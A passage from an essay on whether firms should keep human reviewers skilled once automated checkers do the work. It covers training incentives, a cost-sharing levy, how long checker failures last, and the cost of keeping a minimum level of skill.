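Firms have a further reason to invest too little if clients bear most of the harm. In Gan and Gan's illustration with the middle checker, a firm that bears only 30 per cent of the harm catches 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 per cent for a firm that bears all of it. Making firms compensate clients would help, but firms could still hire people that others have trained.

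Some large companies are still investing in juniors. According to Fore, IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring, Salesforce announced plans to hire 1,000 graduates and interns, and Amazon planned to take on 11,000 software engineering interns in 2026. A large company may keep enough of the people it trains to make the cost worthwhile. But these are company announcements, and they don't show how much practice the new staff will get.

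Practice files are the easiest to share. If 200 files take 400 hours to write, they cost €24,000, or €2,400 per bank if ten banks split the cost. A senior colleague's time is harder to share, because she can't correct ten banks' trainees at once.

A levy could pay for that time. Each bank would pay €100,000 a year into a fund and get it back if it trained a reviewer. The bank that stopped training would save €100,000 but lose the refund, and it would still have to pay the €30,000 bonus. The fund could require each trainee to pass a test without the software before it paid the refund. The levy would still be a burden on small banks that rarely need a new reviewer, and someone would have to keep the test realistic.

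### When keeping the skill is wasteful

Gan and Gan's figures give a good reason for letting skill lapse. Over a long period that includes failures, the firm with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the firm with the weakest checker and the most practised staff. If errors do equal harm whenever they occur, clients are better off with the first firm. Paying people to do manual work that software does better would make the service worse.

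This argument is strongest where a cheap automatic test can establish the right answer. Tomašev and colleagues give mathematical proofs and formal verification of code as examples, and contrast them with open-ended research, which needs either a highly trusted worker or expensive supervision. A firm that relies on such a test still has to notice when the test stops working.

It also holds where a decision can wait. If the advice firm's checker fails for a week, the firm can hold back 200 recommendations, and most people saving for retirement will lose little. A benefits office can't make families wait a week for rent money. The length of failures therefore matters as well as their frequency. A checker that fails for one hour in every 40-hour week is available for about the same share of the time as one that fails for ten weeks every eight years, but only the one-hour failures are easy to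 wait out.

Outside experts can replace a firm's own reserve of people able to check decisions if they arrive before the next important one. But if all the banks use the same checker, they will all call the same consultants when it fails. The consultants must also have learned the work somewhere.

A firm can have a good checker and still keep its people capable. In a version of the illustration where all firms start with the same skill, Gan and Gan require every firm to be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. This requirement adds about 15 per cent to the total cost of the firm with the best checker, including maintenance and the harm from errors. That total is still less than half that of the firm with the weakest checker. The added cost in a real firm could be higher or lower, but it makes sense to estimate the cost of keeping a minimum level of skill before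 giving it up.

None of the alternatives helps if nobody notices the failure. The form that ignored the client's plan to buy a flat never stopped working, so the firm had no reason to hold back recommendations or call a consultant. The firm might not need all three reviewers to stay in full practice, but it should keep at least two who can test the software and recognise such a flaw, in case one leaves.
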